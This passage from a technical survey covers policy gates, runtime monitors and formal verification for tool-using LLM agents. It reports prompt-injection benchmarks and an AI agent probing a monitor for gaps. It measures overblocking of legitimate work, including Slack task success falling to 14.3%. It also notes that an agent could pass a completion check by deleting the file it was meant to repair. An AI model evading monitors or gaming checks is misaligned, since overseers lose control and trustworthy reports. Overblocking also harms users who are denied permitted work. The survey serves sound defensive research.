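Yu and colleagues found that many extracted rules could not work as written. The *static checks* in the third stage look for such faults without running the agent:

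| Check | Fault | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-blocking reachability | The rule blocks a tool that the agent needs in order to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Argument and signature consistency | The condition depends on an input that the blocked tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| Satisfiable domain | No tool in the domain can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
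| Write scope | The rule demands the user's confirmation for tools that only look things up | 5 | 0 |
| Unlimited scope | The rule covers every tool, and NOMOS cannot narrow it down | 11 | 2 |

These faults affected 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. NOMOS also merged duplicates and dropped rules that only a minority of runs produced, leaving ten airline rules and five retail rules.

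Another check detects *contradictory states*. Suppose one rule allows a return only if the order has been delivered, and another only if the order is still pending. No order is both, so the gate would refuse every return. When the gate loads such a pair, it removes the return tool from both rules. This makes returns possible again, but the gate no longer checks them against either rule.

All these checks compare lists of names, so NOMOS needs no model checker or solver to run them. To test whether the checks were useful, Yu and colleagues switched them all off on a fixed set of candidates. Without them, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. Using a more capable language model for extraction did not remove the problem. One such model wrote a rule that blocked all 14 airline tools until the user was authenticated, although no airline tool performs authentication.

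### A rule that nobody can satisfy

The retailer's policy requires the agent to authenticate each user at the start of a conversation by looking up their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The language model turned this clause into a rule that blocked all tools, including the two that look up user IDs, until the user was authenticated.

A model with two states, "user unknown" and "user known", is enough to show the effect. The agent's task is to change an order, and the safety property is that it never changes an order for an unknown user.

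| Rule | Tools available while the user is unknown | Safety property | EF (user known) | EF (order changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| As extracted | None | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| After repair | The two lookup tools | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Only the two lookup tools can change the state from "user unknown" to "user known", and the extracted rule blocks both. EF (user known) therefore fails, so no customer could change an order, however the agent phrased its requests. The safety property still holds, as it did for the robot whose monitor always brakes.

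NOMOS finds this fault without a search. It looks up which tools can satisfy the rule's condition and removes them from the list of blocked tools. This is fast, but it checks only one rule at a time. Suppose one rule blocks the user lookup until the agent has opened an order, and another blocks opening an order until the agent has looked up the user. Neither rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it, so both pass, but the agent can never use either tool. Yu and colleagues built a pair of rules that deadlock this way, and the gate loaded them without a warning. A model checker would find the deadlock because EF fails for both steps.

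*MANTRA* (2026), a method for building tests of agents, comes closer to such a search. It writes out the effects of tool calls over a limited number of steps. If the agent calls a tool at step i, the tool's preconditions must hold at that step, and its effects constrain step i + 1. The solver Z3 then looks for sequences of calls on which the model of the tools and the compliance rules conflict. The same technique could test whether any sequence of up to ten calls completes an order, but a negative answer would not rule out longer sequences.

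### Rules that work but mean the wrong thing

A rule can pass every static check and still contradict the policy clause it is meant to enforce. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they should be sent. The rule passed the static checks because its condition was on the list, the tools existed and their inputs matched.

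Yu and colleagues caught this rule with a test set of recorded runs in which an agent completed its task without the gate. They counted how many calls in those runs each rule would have refused. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests but none of the 44 calls to the tool for restoring a phone line, which the same condition also guarded. They recommend correcting one combination of rule and tool at a time, because deleting the whole rule would also remove useful protection.

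This replay flags a combination if it refuses at least 90% of such calls. None of the airline or retail rules reached that level, but at least one was wrong. The airline's policy lets basic economy passengers change their cabin if they keep their flights, but the rule against modifying basic economy flights blocked these changes too. In a sample of refused calls from successful runs, all 15 of this rule's refusals concerned cabin changes. At least four were wrong, and the other 11 may have been calls that broke parts of the policy the gate did not cover.

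An independent set of hand-written rules did not reveal the error because its author had made the same mistake about cabin changes. The rules agreed with all 228 of the gate's airline refusals. Agreement between two rule sets is weak evidence that a refusal is right if both are based on the same interpretation of the policy.

The gate can also block an action that the user has already approved. In one run, a customer confirmed a booking, but the call failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again, and the gate blocked the retry because each confirmation covers only one attempt. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it transferred them to a human instead. Yu and colleagues defend the block, arguing that a retry may differ from what the customer approved.

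### What the gate costs in legitimate work

In simulated customer service, the gate reduced violations to 2.6% of record-changing calls at the airline and 6.9% at the retailer. The agent's task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6% at the airline and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% at the retailer. Neither change was statistically significant, although the airline improvement was significant when the agent had to complete the same task two, three or four times. A policy violation often counts as a failed task in the benchmark because it leaves the airline's records in the wrong state. Preventing violations can therefore raise the score and hide the effect of blocking legitimate work.

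AgentDojo, another benchmark, measures this effect more directly by running harmless tasks separately from simulated attacks. It comes without a policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas. Two of these are Workspace, which covers email, calendars and files, and Slack, a workplace messaging service.

| Area | Harmless tasks completed without the gate | With the gate | Loss in points | 95% interval for the change | Successful attacks, without and with the gate |
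|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% | 5.0 | −20.0 to +10.0 | 10.0%, 3.6% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 | −20.8 to +2.1 | 46.5%, 0% |
| Workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% | 22.5 | −37.5 to −7.5 | 7.3%, 0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% | 76.2 | −90.5 to −57.1 | 70.5%, 0% |

The losses on travel and banking are not statistically significant. The travel loss is one task out of 20. The banking loss is four runs out of 48, and the gate refused a call in only three runs. The intervals are wide, so the true loss in either area could still be as high as 20 points.

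The losses on workspace and Slack are significant. Most of the difference between areas comes from one kind of rule, which lets the agent act only on *targets* the user has named, such as a payee, a message recipient or a web page.

The banking rule rarely blocks a legitimate payment, because customers usually name the person they want to pay and the rule also accepts anyone in the account's transaction history. One exception is a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The account number appears only in the file, so the gate refuses the payment.

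This exception is normal on Slack. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to the team. The user has not given the article's address, so the agent has to get it from Bob's message. An attacker could also have put an address in a message, and the rule cannot distinguish the two. The runway robot's monitor had the same problem distinguishing lamps from people before the robot received its third laser scanner.

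The original Slack rule depended on an input called "recipient", which most of the Slack tools it covered did not have, so it never blocked those tools. A static check for argument consistency detected this and substituted a broader condition that applies to any target. Successful attacks then fell from 15 out of 105 to none, but the success rate on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The earlier rules had allowed more work partly because the Slack rule did not function for most of its tools.

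A weak rule also kept the checks from blocking more legitimate travel tasks. The policy allows a calendar event only if the user requested its title and participants, but the compiled rule checks only whether the user asked for some kind of change. Some legitimate tasks take their event titles from a template, so enforcing the full clause would probably block them.

The static checks could not predict any of these drawbacks because they use the candidate rules, the tools' inputs and two tables of conditions, none of which describes the work users want done. Assessing task-based permissiveness requires a list of that work. Replaying recorded runs could have supplied some of this information, but Yu and colleagues did not do this on AgentDojo.

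An area where one set of rules rarely interrupts harmless runs can see frequent interruptions under another. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied general approval rules to recorded AgentDojo runs. One rule required approval before every payment. The recordings contain no approvals, so the rules fired on 79.2% of harmless banking runs, compared with 11.1% on travel and 29.3% overall. They did not rerun the agent, so these figures measure how often the rules would have intervened, not how many tasks would have failed.

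### Solvers, program verifiers and test sets

Three other systems turn written requirements into executable rules, but they use logical tools that NOMOS does not use. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver and records of harmless tasks. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates agents' instructions into Cedar, a language for writing permissions. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) generates policy code and proves properties of it. None of the four systems uses a model checker to explore sequences of tool calls.

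| System | What checks the rules before use | What can reveal unnecessary blocking |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Comparisons of names | Replay of recorded runs |
| ActGov | The solver Z3 | Records of harmless tasks |
| Cedar translation | Cedar's logical analysis and a language model | Logical analysis for contradictions, a language model for meaning |
| VeriGuard | The program verifier Nagini and generated tests | Generated tests |

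### Learning from harmless tasks

ActGov describes each proposed call by a fixed set of facts, such as whether it sends data out, whether the user's task permits the tool and where each input came from. A language model drafts the rules. Z3 then searches for a combination of facts that the rules would allow but a safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the language model revises the rules. The rules pass if Z3 proves that no such combination exists.

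This proof covers every combination of facts, but it checks each call separately and doesn't cover sequences of calls. A rule set that blocked every call would pass, so ActGov also uses records of harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict, and the language model revises those as well. In the main experiment, this took ten rounds, and people reviewed the results.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rules with four different language models as agents. Success on harmless tasks fell by 4 to 14 points on AgentDojo and by 0 to 17 points on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to find their targets by reading. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded on either benchmark.

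ActGov probably blocks fewer legitimate tasks than a rule like the one on Slack because it can accept a target that the user did not name, but only if earlier permitted steps connect that target to the user's task. However, a language model supplies some of the facts, including where an input came from, and the solver's proof assumes they are correct.

The records of harmless tasks matter as much as the solver. When Zhang and colleagues used rules developed on one benchmark to protect an agent on the other, no attacks succeeded, but most legitimate work stopped:

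| Tested on | No rules | Rules developed on the same benchmark | Rules developed on the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 76.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| AgentDojo | 87.8% | 75.5% | 22.4% |

Even the results within a single benchmark may be optimistic. Zhang and colleagues split the combinations of user task and attack into a training half and a test half, so the same user task could appear in both. AgentDyn has 60 harmless user tasks, and every reported success rate on them is a multiple of one sixtieth, so the test probably used all 60, including some that had helped shape the rules.

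In a separate experiment without human review, three language models wrote rules from the same AgentDyn data. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded under each rule set, but success on harmless tasks ranged from 28.3% to 53.3%.

### Policies written in Cedar

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, developed Cedar and uses it to control agents' tool calls. Cedar refuses every call that no rule permits, and a *forbid* rule always overrides a *permit* rule. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives two examples of faults that logical analysis can find:

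- A rule permits refunds only for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum. Nobody has two tiers, so the rule permits nothing.
- One rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers. The second rule cancels the first, so Gold customers can get no refunds at all.

AWS says its automated checks identify overly restrictive policies, among other problems. The analysis can also show whether a new version of a policy permits more or less than the old one. But it cannot determine from the rules alone whether a consistent rule blocks something the company wants done.

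Mondl and colleagues combine Cedar's analysis with a second language model that judges whether the rules match the original text. They tested the result on recordings of agents working with simulated patient records in MedAgentBench. Their rules came mainly from an 88-rule policy by another research team, which had coded 23 of those rules by hand.

The Cedar rules blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which an agent tried to change a patient's record. Mondl and colleagues present this rate as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written code. But a rule that blocked every change would have blocked 100% of them, and Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete.

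One of the rules that fired most often requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm it before any change. A live agent could respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, which a recorded agent cannot do, so some of the blocked runs might have succeeded with a live agent.

In some settings, no user is available to answer that question. Yu and colleagues' first banking policy also required a separate confirmation, but each AgentDojo task consists of a single instruction, so nobody was there to confirm. The requirement could be satisfied in principle, but not in those tasks. Yu and colleagues replaced it after studying harmless runs.

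Another Cedar rule is stricter than the policy it came from. Under the policy, the agent must ask whether a duplicate entry is intended. The system had no way to record the answer, so the Cedar rule forbids all duplicates. If a nurse measured the same temperature twice in one session, the agent could not record the second reading, even at the nurse's request. The rule does not contradict any other rule and still permits most entries, so a search for contradictions would not flag it.

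Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections entirely if rules make an agent too hard to use.

### What happens after a refusal

VeriGuard's language model writes a policy as a Python function, with conditions that must hold before and after it runs. Nagini proves that whenever the first set of conditions holds, the function's result meets the second. Miculicich and colleagues note that a person still has to confirm that these conditions express what the user wanted. On a benchmark of web tasks with access restrictions, 5% to 9% of VeriGuard's refusals were wrong, even though the policy code had gone through verification.

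They also compared different responses to a violation. All the runs in this test included a simulated attack, so the results do not measure the cost on harmless tasks, but they show how much the response matters:

| Response to a violation | User's task completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 38.1% | 0% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 44.6% | 0% |
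| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 62.1% | 11.9% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 63.3% | 0% |

Blocking the call and asking for a new plan was as safe as ending the task, and it let the agent complete almost two thirds of its tasks. A proof about the policy code cannot show how the two responses differ, because it covers only the decision to refuse, not what the agent does next.

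*Soteria* (2026) runs the check before the agent starts work. The agent writes a complete plan, and the program verifier Dafny checks that every tool call meets its preconditions, that every possible run of the plan complies with the policy, and that the plan cannot get stuck partway. This can prevent a refusal in the middle of a task, but the agent still cannot do a legitimate task if the policy rules out every plan for it.

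## Rules that depend on what an AI agent has already done

Cedar gives the same answer to the same request, whatever the agent did earlier. This makes its decisions easier to audit and analyse, but it leaves Cedar unable to express rules about sequences (InfoQ, 2026). Companies want many rules of this kind, for example that an agent must get approval before acting, stay under a running total, or contact nobody outside the company after handling confidential data. To apply the last of these, a monitor needs a record of whether the agent has handled such data, because the request alone does not show it.

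A model checker can check a rule that depends on past actions if the state records the relevant history. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from emailing outside addresses after it reads a secret. The email looks the same whether or not the agent has read one. If the state records whether it has, the two situations become different states, and the rule becomes an ordinary safety invariant.

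Designers still have to choose what to record. In August 2026, AWS introduced Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on a log of past events. AWS also offers temporal policies in a commercial product, but according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the recorded session does not carry across accounts or regions. The gateway that checks an agent's calls must therefore be in the same account and region as all the tools behind it.

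Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tether* that a log is a poor record of where a file's contents came from. A rule that forbids uploading any file written after the agent read a confidential one would also block harmless files, and a narrower rule has to spell out each pattern of copying that matters. Tether, their monitor for coding agents, attaches labels to the files instead.

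### Labels that follow the data

Tether's state has three parts:

- Every file and network address has a label for the confidentiality and trustworthiness of its contents.
- The agent has a *taint*, which combines the labels of everything it has seen.
- The agent also has a privilege level, either ordinary user or administrator.

Confidentiality has four levels: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Data are also either Trusted or Untrusted. When data from several sources mix, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind.

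The policy language describes everything an agent does with 11 actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. Each rule names an action and a condition on the state, and a single refusal overrides any number of permissions. One example rule allows an upload to an unapproved host only if the agent's taint and the file's label are both Public. In the following sequence, the agent's taint stays Public throughout:

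| Step | Action | Resulting label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload a report | Report: Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copy a confidential server list to a temporary file | Temporary file: Sensitive | Allow |
| 3 | Copy the temporary file over the report | Report: Sensitive | Allow |
| 4 | Upload the report | Report: Sensitive | Refuse |
| 5 | Upload a status file copied from a public template | Status file: Public | Allow |

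Steps 1 and 4 are the same request, but the report's label has changed. Each copy passes its label on, so one rule works for any number of copies and still allows step 5.

Copying moves data between files without showing the data to the agent. If the agent had displayed the server list, its taint would have risen to Sensitive, and the rule would have blocked step 5 as well. None of the 11 actions lowers the taint, so the agent could never again upload anything to that host. In CTL terms, the upload is reachable at the start but not from every later state. The restriction exists because a language model can repeat what it has read in anything it writes. Sistla and colleagues say designers could add an action that releases data from its label.

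### A proof for sequences of any length

The policy that Sistla and colleagues used in their experiments has 24 rules, and they proved that it preserves seven invariants:

| Invariant | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| No secret access | If the agent starts without Secret data, it never sees any |
| No tainted escalation | After seeing Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the agent cannot gain privileges |
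| System integrity | The agent cannot change, create or delete protected system files, apart from listed exemptions |
| No tainted protected edits | After seeing Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the agent cannot change any protected file except caches |
| No exfiltration | Secret data stay on local hosts, and Sensitive data reach only local hosts and the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | No data go to a blocked host |
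| Host allowlist | If a task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent contacts only those, local hosts and the application's own services |

Each proof has to show that no finite sequence of allowed actions leads to a bad state, which is the safety formula AG ¬cata in another form. An agent can keep creating files, so a program that listed the states one by one would never finish. Sistla and colleagues use *induction* instead, which needs only the start and a single step. For the taint in the first invariant, the argument runs roughly as follows:

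1. At the start, the taint is at most Sensitive, by assumption.
2. Suppose it is still at most Sensitive after some number of actions. Only reading data and receiving a network response can raise it, and the policy allows these only if the source's label is at most Sensitive. The new taint combines two labels that are both at most Sensitive, so it cannot be Secret.
3. If the policy refuses an action, the state does not change.

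The taint therefore stays at or below Sensitive after one action, after two, and after any finite number.

This shows only that the taint never becomes Secret. The invariant also requires that data labelled Secret at the start never reach the agent, even through copies. Proving this takes a stronger statement that every step preserves, for instance that every file containing any of this data still has the label Secret. If a copy could lose its label, the proof would fail.

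A language model writes the proofs, and the proof checker Lean 4 verifies them, so a mistake by the model cannot produce a false theorem. If no proof succeeds, the language model looks for a sequence that reaches a bad state, and Lean confirms the counterexample.

All seven invariants would also hold for a policy that refused every action, and the second and fourth permanently bar an agent that has seen Untrusted data from gaining privileges. The invariants therefore don't show whether the policy leaves enough work possible, which Sistla and colleagues investigated by experiment.

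### What the proof assumes

The proof concerns the 11 abstract actions, but a real agent issues commands. A component called Isolate runs each command in a temporary sandbox, records the program's requests to the operating system and holds outgoing network traffic. It infers the abstract actions from these records and passes them to the policy. If the policy allows them, Isolate makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

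If Isolate misses an action, the guarantee no longer applies. Sistla and colleagues tested Isolate by generating sequences of file operations, carrying them out in many ways, and comparing the actions it inferred with the intended ones. They also had an AI agent attack the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of the monitor as they repaired the gaps the agent exposed.

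The initial labels must also be correct, since the policy does not protect a secret file that someone has labelled Public. The policy also does not account for the meaning of an agent's actions, so if an agent may edit a program, Tether cannot detect whether the edit is malicious.

### How much legitimate work Tether blocks

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code that uses a language model to judge commands:

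| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

With Tether's policy in its instructions, Auto Mode blocked slightly less of the harmless work than Tether did, but it missed more than a tenth of the attacks.

Tether blocked 74 harmless runs. In 50 of them, the agent edited a protected file that its task description did not mention, and in seven it contacted an undeclared host. Sistla and colleagues consider these refusals correct, though some of the edits came from installing software, which a task may implicitly require. The other 17 runs involved commands such as a search through every file on the machine. Isolate detects that the search opened a secret file but cannot detect whether the agent used the contents, so it treats the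 agent as having read them. This keeps the safety proof valid but causes extra blocking, as does leaving an impossible transition in a robot model.

Several features of the experiment may make 4.7% too low for ordinary use:

- Someone set the labels and permitted hosts for each task from its description. An operator would have to do the same.
- Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs. If those runs overlap with the final test, the policy may block more on new tasks.
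- The test left out runs with background processes or database operations, whose effects Tether cannot yet trace. It can intercept them, but only to block them or ask the user.

When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms for each attack. In 10,000 runs with ten attacks, a monitor with these rates would stop all ten attacks and about 470 harmless runs. Asking the user instead of refusing would let some of those harmless runs continue, but the user would face about 47 false alarms for every real one.

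Sistla and colleagues do not report Tether's running time, but they say that strace, which records programs' requests to the operating system, slowed their experiments considerably, and they suggest faster replacements. The check itself probably causes little of the delay, since Kekatos and colleagues found that MonPoly, a monitor for temporal-logic rules, processed at least 52,000 events per second using at most 14 megabytes of memory.

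### Attempts and effects

In Tether, a refused action leaves the state unchanged. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) explains that a monitor without this property can block everything that follows a single refusal.

Ferrando's example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. Before it applies a destructive repair, it needs an approval and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the system). Suppose a monitor checks that the agent never *requests* such a repair without both. If the agent makes that request, the monitor blocks it, and the property stays false because the request can't be undone. This is correct for an audit record. But if the same monitor serves as a gate that refuses every request while the property is false, the agent can do nothing more.

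One tempting repair is to reset the monitor after each refusal. This removes the record of the forbidden attempt, but it removes the approval too. Ferrando's solution is a gate that asks whether the effects completed so far, followed by the proposed one, form an allowed sequence. With u for the completed effects, x for the proposed effect and L for the set of allowed sequences, the test is

**ux ∈ L**

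The three designs treat the same four requests differently:

| Request | Gate that records attempts | Gate reset after each refusal | Gate that checks effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Validate the approval | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 2. Apply the repair, with no checkpoint yet | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 3. Create a checkpoint | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| 4. Apply the repair | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

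At request 4, u contains the approval and the checkpoint but not the refused repair. Adding the repair to u gives an allowed sequence, but the gate with a reset refuses the repair because it no longer has a record of the approval.

For other rules, a reset makes the system unsafe. Suppose a rule forbids an agent that has read a secret from sending anything outside. The monitor refuses the agent's first outside message, but a reset then deletes the record that the agent read the secret, so the gate would allow the next message.

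Ferrando proves by induction that the corrected gate keeps every sequence of effects within L, under four conditions. Every effect must pass through the gate. The gate must handle requests one at a time, so that its history is complete when it checks each one. It must reject every effect that would take the sequence outside L. Finally, a rejection or a failure of the monitor must stop the action. The second condition is easy to overlook in a system that runs several tools at once, where two actions may each be acceptable alone but not together.

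Refused requests can still affect whether a later request is allowed if a rule measures the age of an approval or checkpoint in steps. In Ferrando's experiments, an approval was valid for six steps and a checkpoint for three, and every request counted as a step, even if it was refused. If three requests were refused after a checkpoint, the checkpoint would be too old to allow a repair on the fourth request. A designer who wants an approval to last an hour needs to use timestamps instead of step counts.

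Ferrando tested two monitors on seven scripted sequences. One checked approvals, checkpoints and a label marking secret reports, and the other checked where reports were going and what they contained. Without monitors, all six unsafe requests went through. Each monitor alone let two through. Together, they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe requests.

A second experiment tested a monitor that lacked part of the agent's history. The agent was allowed to send a report only if it had an approval for the same incident. When the monitor had no information about approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. When it had the approvals but not the incidents they belonged to, it allowed one unsafe report. The tests are small, but they show that missing history can cause a monitor to block safe actions or allow unsafe ones.

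In separate timing tests, a tool call took 0.3 milliseconds with no monitors attached and 1.2 milliseconds with eight. These monitors answered immediately, so the figures include the time needed to consult them but not the time real analysis would take.

### Temporal logic on recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues examined how well history-dependent rules work on existing records of agents. They used a logic that can refer to the order of events, the time between them and data such as a payee's name. Their five general rules all require an earlier approval for a risky kind of action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or configuration. The rule for deletions and other destructive actions is

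**□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))**

At every moment (□), for every action a, if a is destructive, then someone approved it at that moment or earlier (◆).

The researchers ran these rules over records from AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks in which individually harmless tool calls add up to something harmful. In AgentDojo, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks and only at that call in another 17.7%, for a total of 70.1%. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks. Three other monitoring programs produced the same STAC totals as MonPoly, so the errors lie in the rules or the records, not in the evaluation of the formulas.

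AgentDojo lacks recorded approvals, which made the rules fire on 29.3% of harmless runs. STAC has the same problem, with an approval in only six of its 483 records. Without approvals, the deletion rule flags every deletion, as a list of forbidden words would. Better record-keeping could not fix this for AgentDojo, because each task is a single instruction and the user has no chance to approve an action. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with a simulated user who can reply, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

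Where the records do contain useful history, it reduces false alarms:

| Rule | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any bank transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to a payee absent from earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any outgoing email or shared file | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an address absent from earlier directory data | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Using the history of payees almost halves the number of false alarms, but the rule then misses some attacks that the cruder rule flags. The table covers only 25 harmless runs in banking and 46 in the workspace area, but across many language models, using the payee's history removed the false alarm from 75 of 700 harmless banking runs. These rules need history from a trustworthy source, so Kekatos and colleagues recommend accepting a payee only if it appears in the result of a lookup that the agent itself made.

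None of the benchmarks records the time of each event, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test rules with deadlines. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours, as the rule required. These tests show that the logic can express such rules, but they don't measure how often the rules would stop an attack or block useful work.

### Checking plans before or during execution

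Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, surveyed 38 studies and sorted them by when the check takes place:

| Time of the check | Studies | Typical methods | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before execution | 15 | Model checking of plans, checks of workflow graphs, program verification | Most need a finite workflow, known in advance |
| During execution | 8 | Rules that check each action, forecasts of coming violations | Cannot examine actions the agent has not yet proposed |
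| After execution | 6 | Language models as critics, safety benchmarks | Cannot prevent the harm |

The other nine studies have no fixed time of checking. AgentProof, which belongs to the first group, examines the graph of possible steps in an agent's workflow. It found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows and handles graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. But agents often choose their next step only after seeing the result of the last one, in which case there is no complete graph to check. AgentSpec, in the second group, works in such cases because it tests its rules before each action, which takes milliseconds per rule. Of the six enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, it is the only one with a running time stated in milliseconds.

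Tether combines the two approaches. Lean checks the policy in advance, and the monitor applies it to each action as it occurs. The proof covers actions the agent has not yet proposed, because the same policy will govern them, but it does not show whether the agent can still finish its task. A check of the whole plan could show in advance that reading a certain file would make a later upload impossible, whereas with Tether this becomes clear only when it refuses the upload.

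The survey also describes a study on τ-bench in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks safely and correctly, because after a refusal they often tried something else that was forbidden. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as very low, since it comes from one study of two models. Agent-C, another system in the survey, replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one instead of only refusing it. With GPT-5 as the agent, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%.

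## When a passed check misleads

A safety formula can pass because the rules block everything. Worse, it can pass because a mistake in the model removed the behaviour that the formula was meant to rule out. The checker reports the same result in both cases.

### Proofs about nothing

In the speed-limit model, v is 0 for low speed, 1 for the margin and 2 for the catastrophe. An engineer means to state that the speed cannot skip a class, but mistakenly writes that the next class must equal the current one. The robot then stays at v = 0 forever, so AG ¬cata holds even without a monitor. Checking whether v = 1 is reachable exposes the mistake, because EF (v = 1) fails.

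That check misses another mistake. Suppose the constraints require the robot to start at v = 0 and also require v to always be at least 1. No state meets both conditions, so the model has no initial state. NuSMV's *FAQ* explains that the program tests a formula in all the initial states from which a run can continue, so every formula passes if there are none. The table below gives the verdicts for the model without a monitor.

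| Model | AG ¬cata | EF (v = 1) | EF cata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Speed class cannot change | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| No initial state | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The simplest safeguard is to remove the monitor's rules and check AG ¬cata again. The property should now fail, and the checker should return a path to the accident. Checking EF cata is not equivalent, because the model with no initial state passes that check too.

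A check can also mislead when the model has several initial states. In a NuSMV example with two initial states, EF b and its negation both fail because each is false in one of them. An engineer who checks the negation to get a path to a required state may therefore get a path from one starting position even though the robot cannot reach that state from another.

A *deadlock*, a state with no next state, can also produce an empty proof. In another example from the FAQ, a counter starts at 0, rises by one at each step and must stay below 100. The counter has no permitted next value after 99, so no run can continue forever. NuSMV reports that the counter is always 0, because its method covers only infinite runs, and any claim about all of them is true if there are none. NuSMV prints a warning only if the user has asked for more detailed output.

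This matters for accidents because a crash is a natural place for a model to end. If the catastrophic state had no next state, the same method would ignore every run that ended in a crash. SMOF's template avoids this by letting a catastrophic state lead back to itself. A monitor can also create deadlocks, for example if one intervention requires the speed to fall while another requires it to rise, so engineers need to check for deadlocks both with and without the rules.

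*nuXmv debugging models* (Magnago, 2020) describes a model in which two processes share a resource and must never use it at the same time. The safety property holds, but only because neither process ever uses the resource. Only 6 of the model's 54 states are reachable, and both processes are in their starting position in all six. When the resource is free, both try to claim it in the same step, but each claim requires a different value in the same shared variable, so the model has no next state.

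The tool's deadlock check finds this fault, but the first deadlock it reports is in a state the processes cannot reach. An engineer has to find out which reported deadlocks are reachable before deciding what to repair.

### Detecting vacuous passes

Researchers say that a formula passes *vacuously* if part of it has no influence on the verdict. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, use the example

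**AG (request → AF acknowledgment)**

A formula can use the operator AF, which means that something eventually happens on every path, to require an acknowledgment after every request. A system that never receives a request satisfies this formula vacuously. Researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

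If the suspicious part occurs only once in the formula, one more check is enough to test it. In this example, the engineer replaces "AF acknowledgment" with "false" and runs the check again. The new formula holds only if no request ever arrives, so if it passes too, the original pass was vacuous. Parts that occur several times are harder to test, which is partly why Gurfinkel and Chechik developed a new definition of vacuity.

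This test suits rules that require a response to a hazard. The welding cell's mitigation formula and the highway enforcer's rule to slow down when the gap is too small would both pass in a model where no hazard ever occurs. The test is much less useful for AG ¬cata. Replacing ¬cata with "false" gives AG false, which fails in any model with an initial state from which a run can continue, so the test would not detect the robot that stays at v = 0. Checking AG ¬cata without the monitor would detect it.

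Vacuity also affects checks on whether AI agents have finished their work. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (*Bounded Loops*, 2026) found 47 checks in their own published catalogue that passed when the thing to be checked was missing. An agent could satisfy such a check by deleting the file it was supposed to correct. One check for invented legal citations searched only for citation formats that appeared in its list of real cases, so it accepted a document that cited an invented case in another format.

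The remedy is to require that the file or citation exists before judging it. After repairing the checks, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 deliberately damaged results, and the checks accepted none. When the researchers introduced new kinds of damage without changing the checks, the checks accepted 23.3%. The first result was better partly because the same test set had guided the repairs.

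### A possible task may never finish

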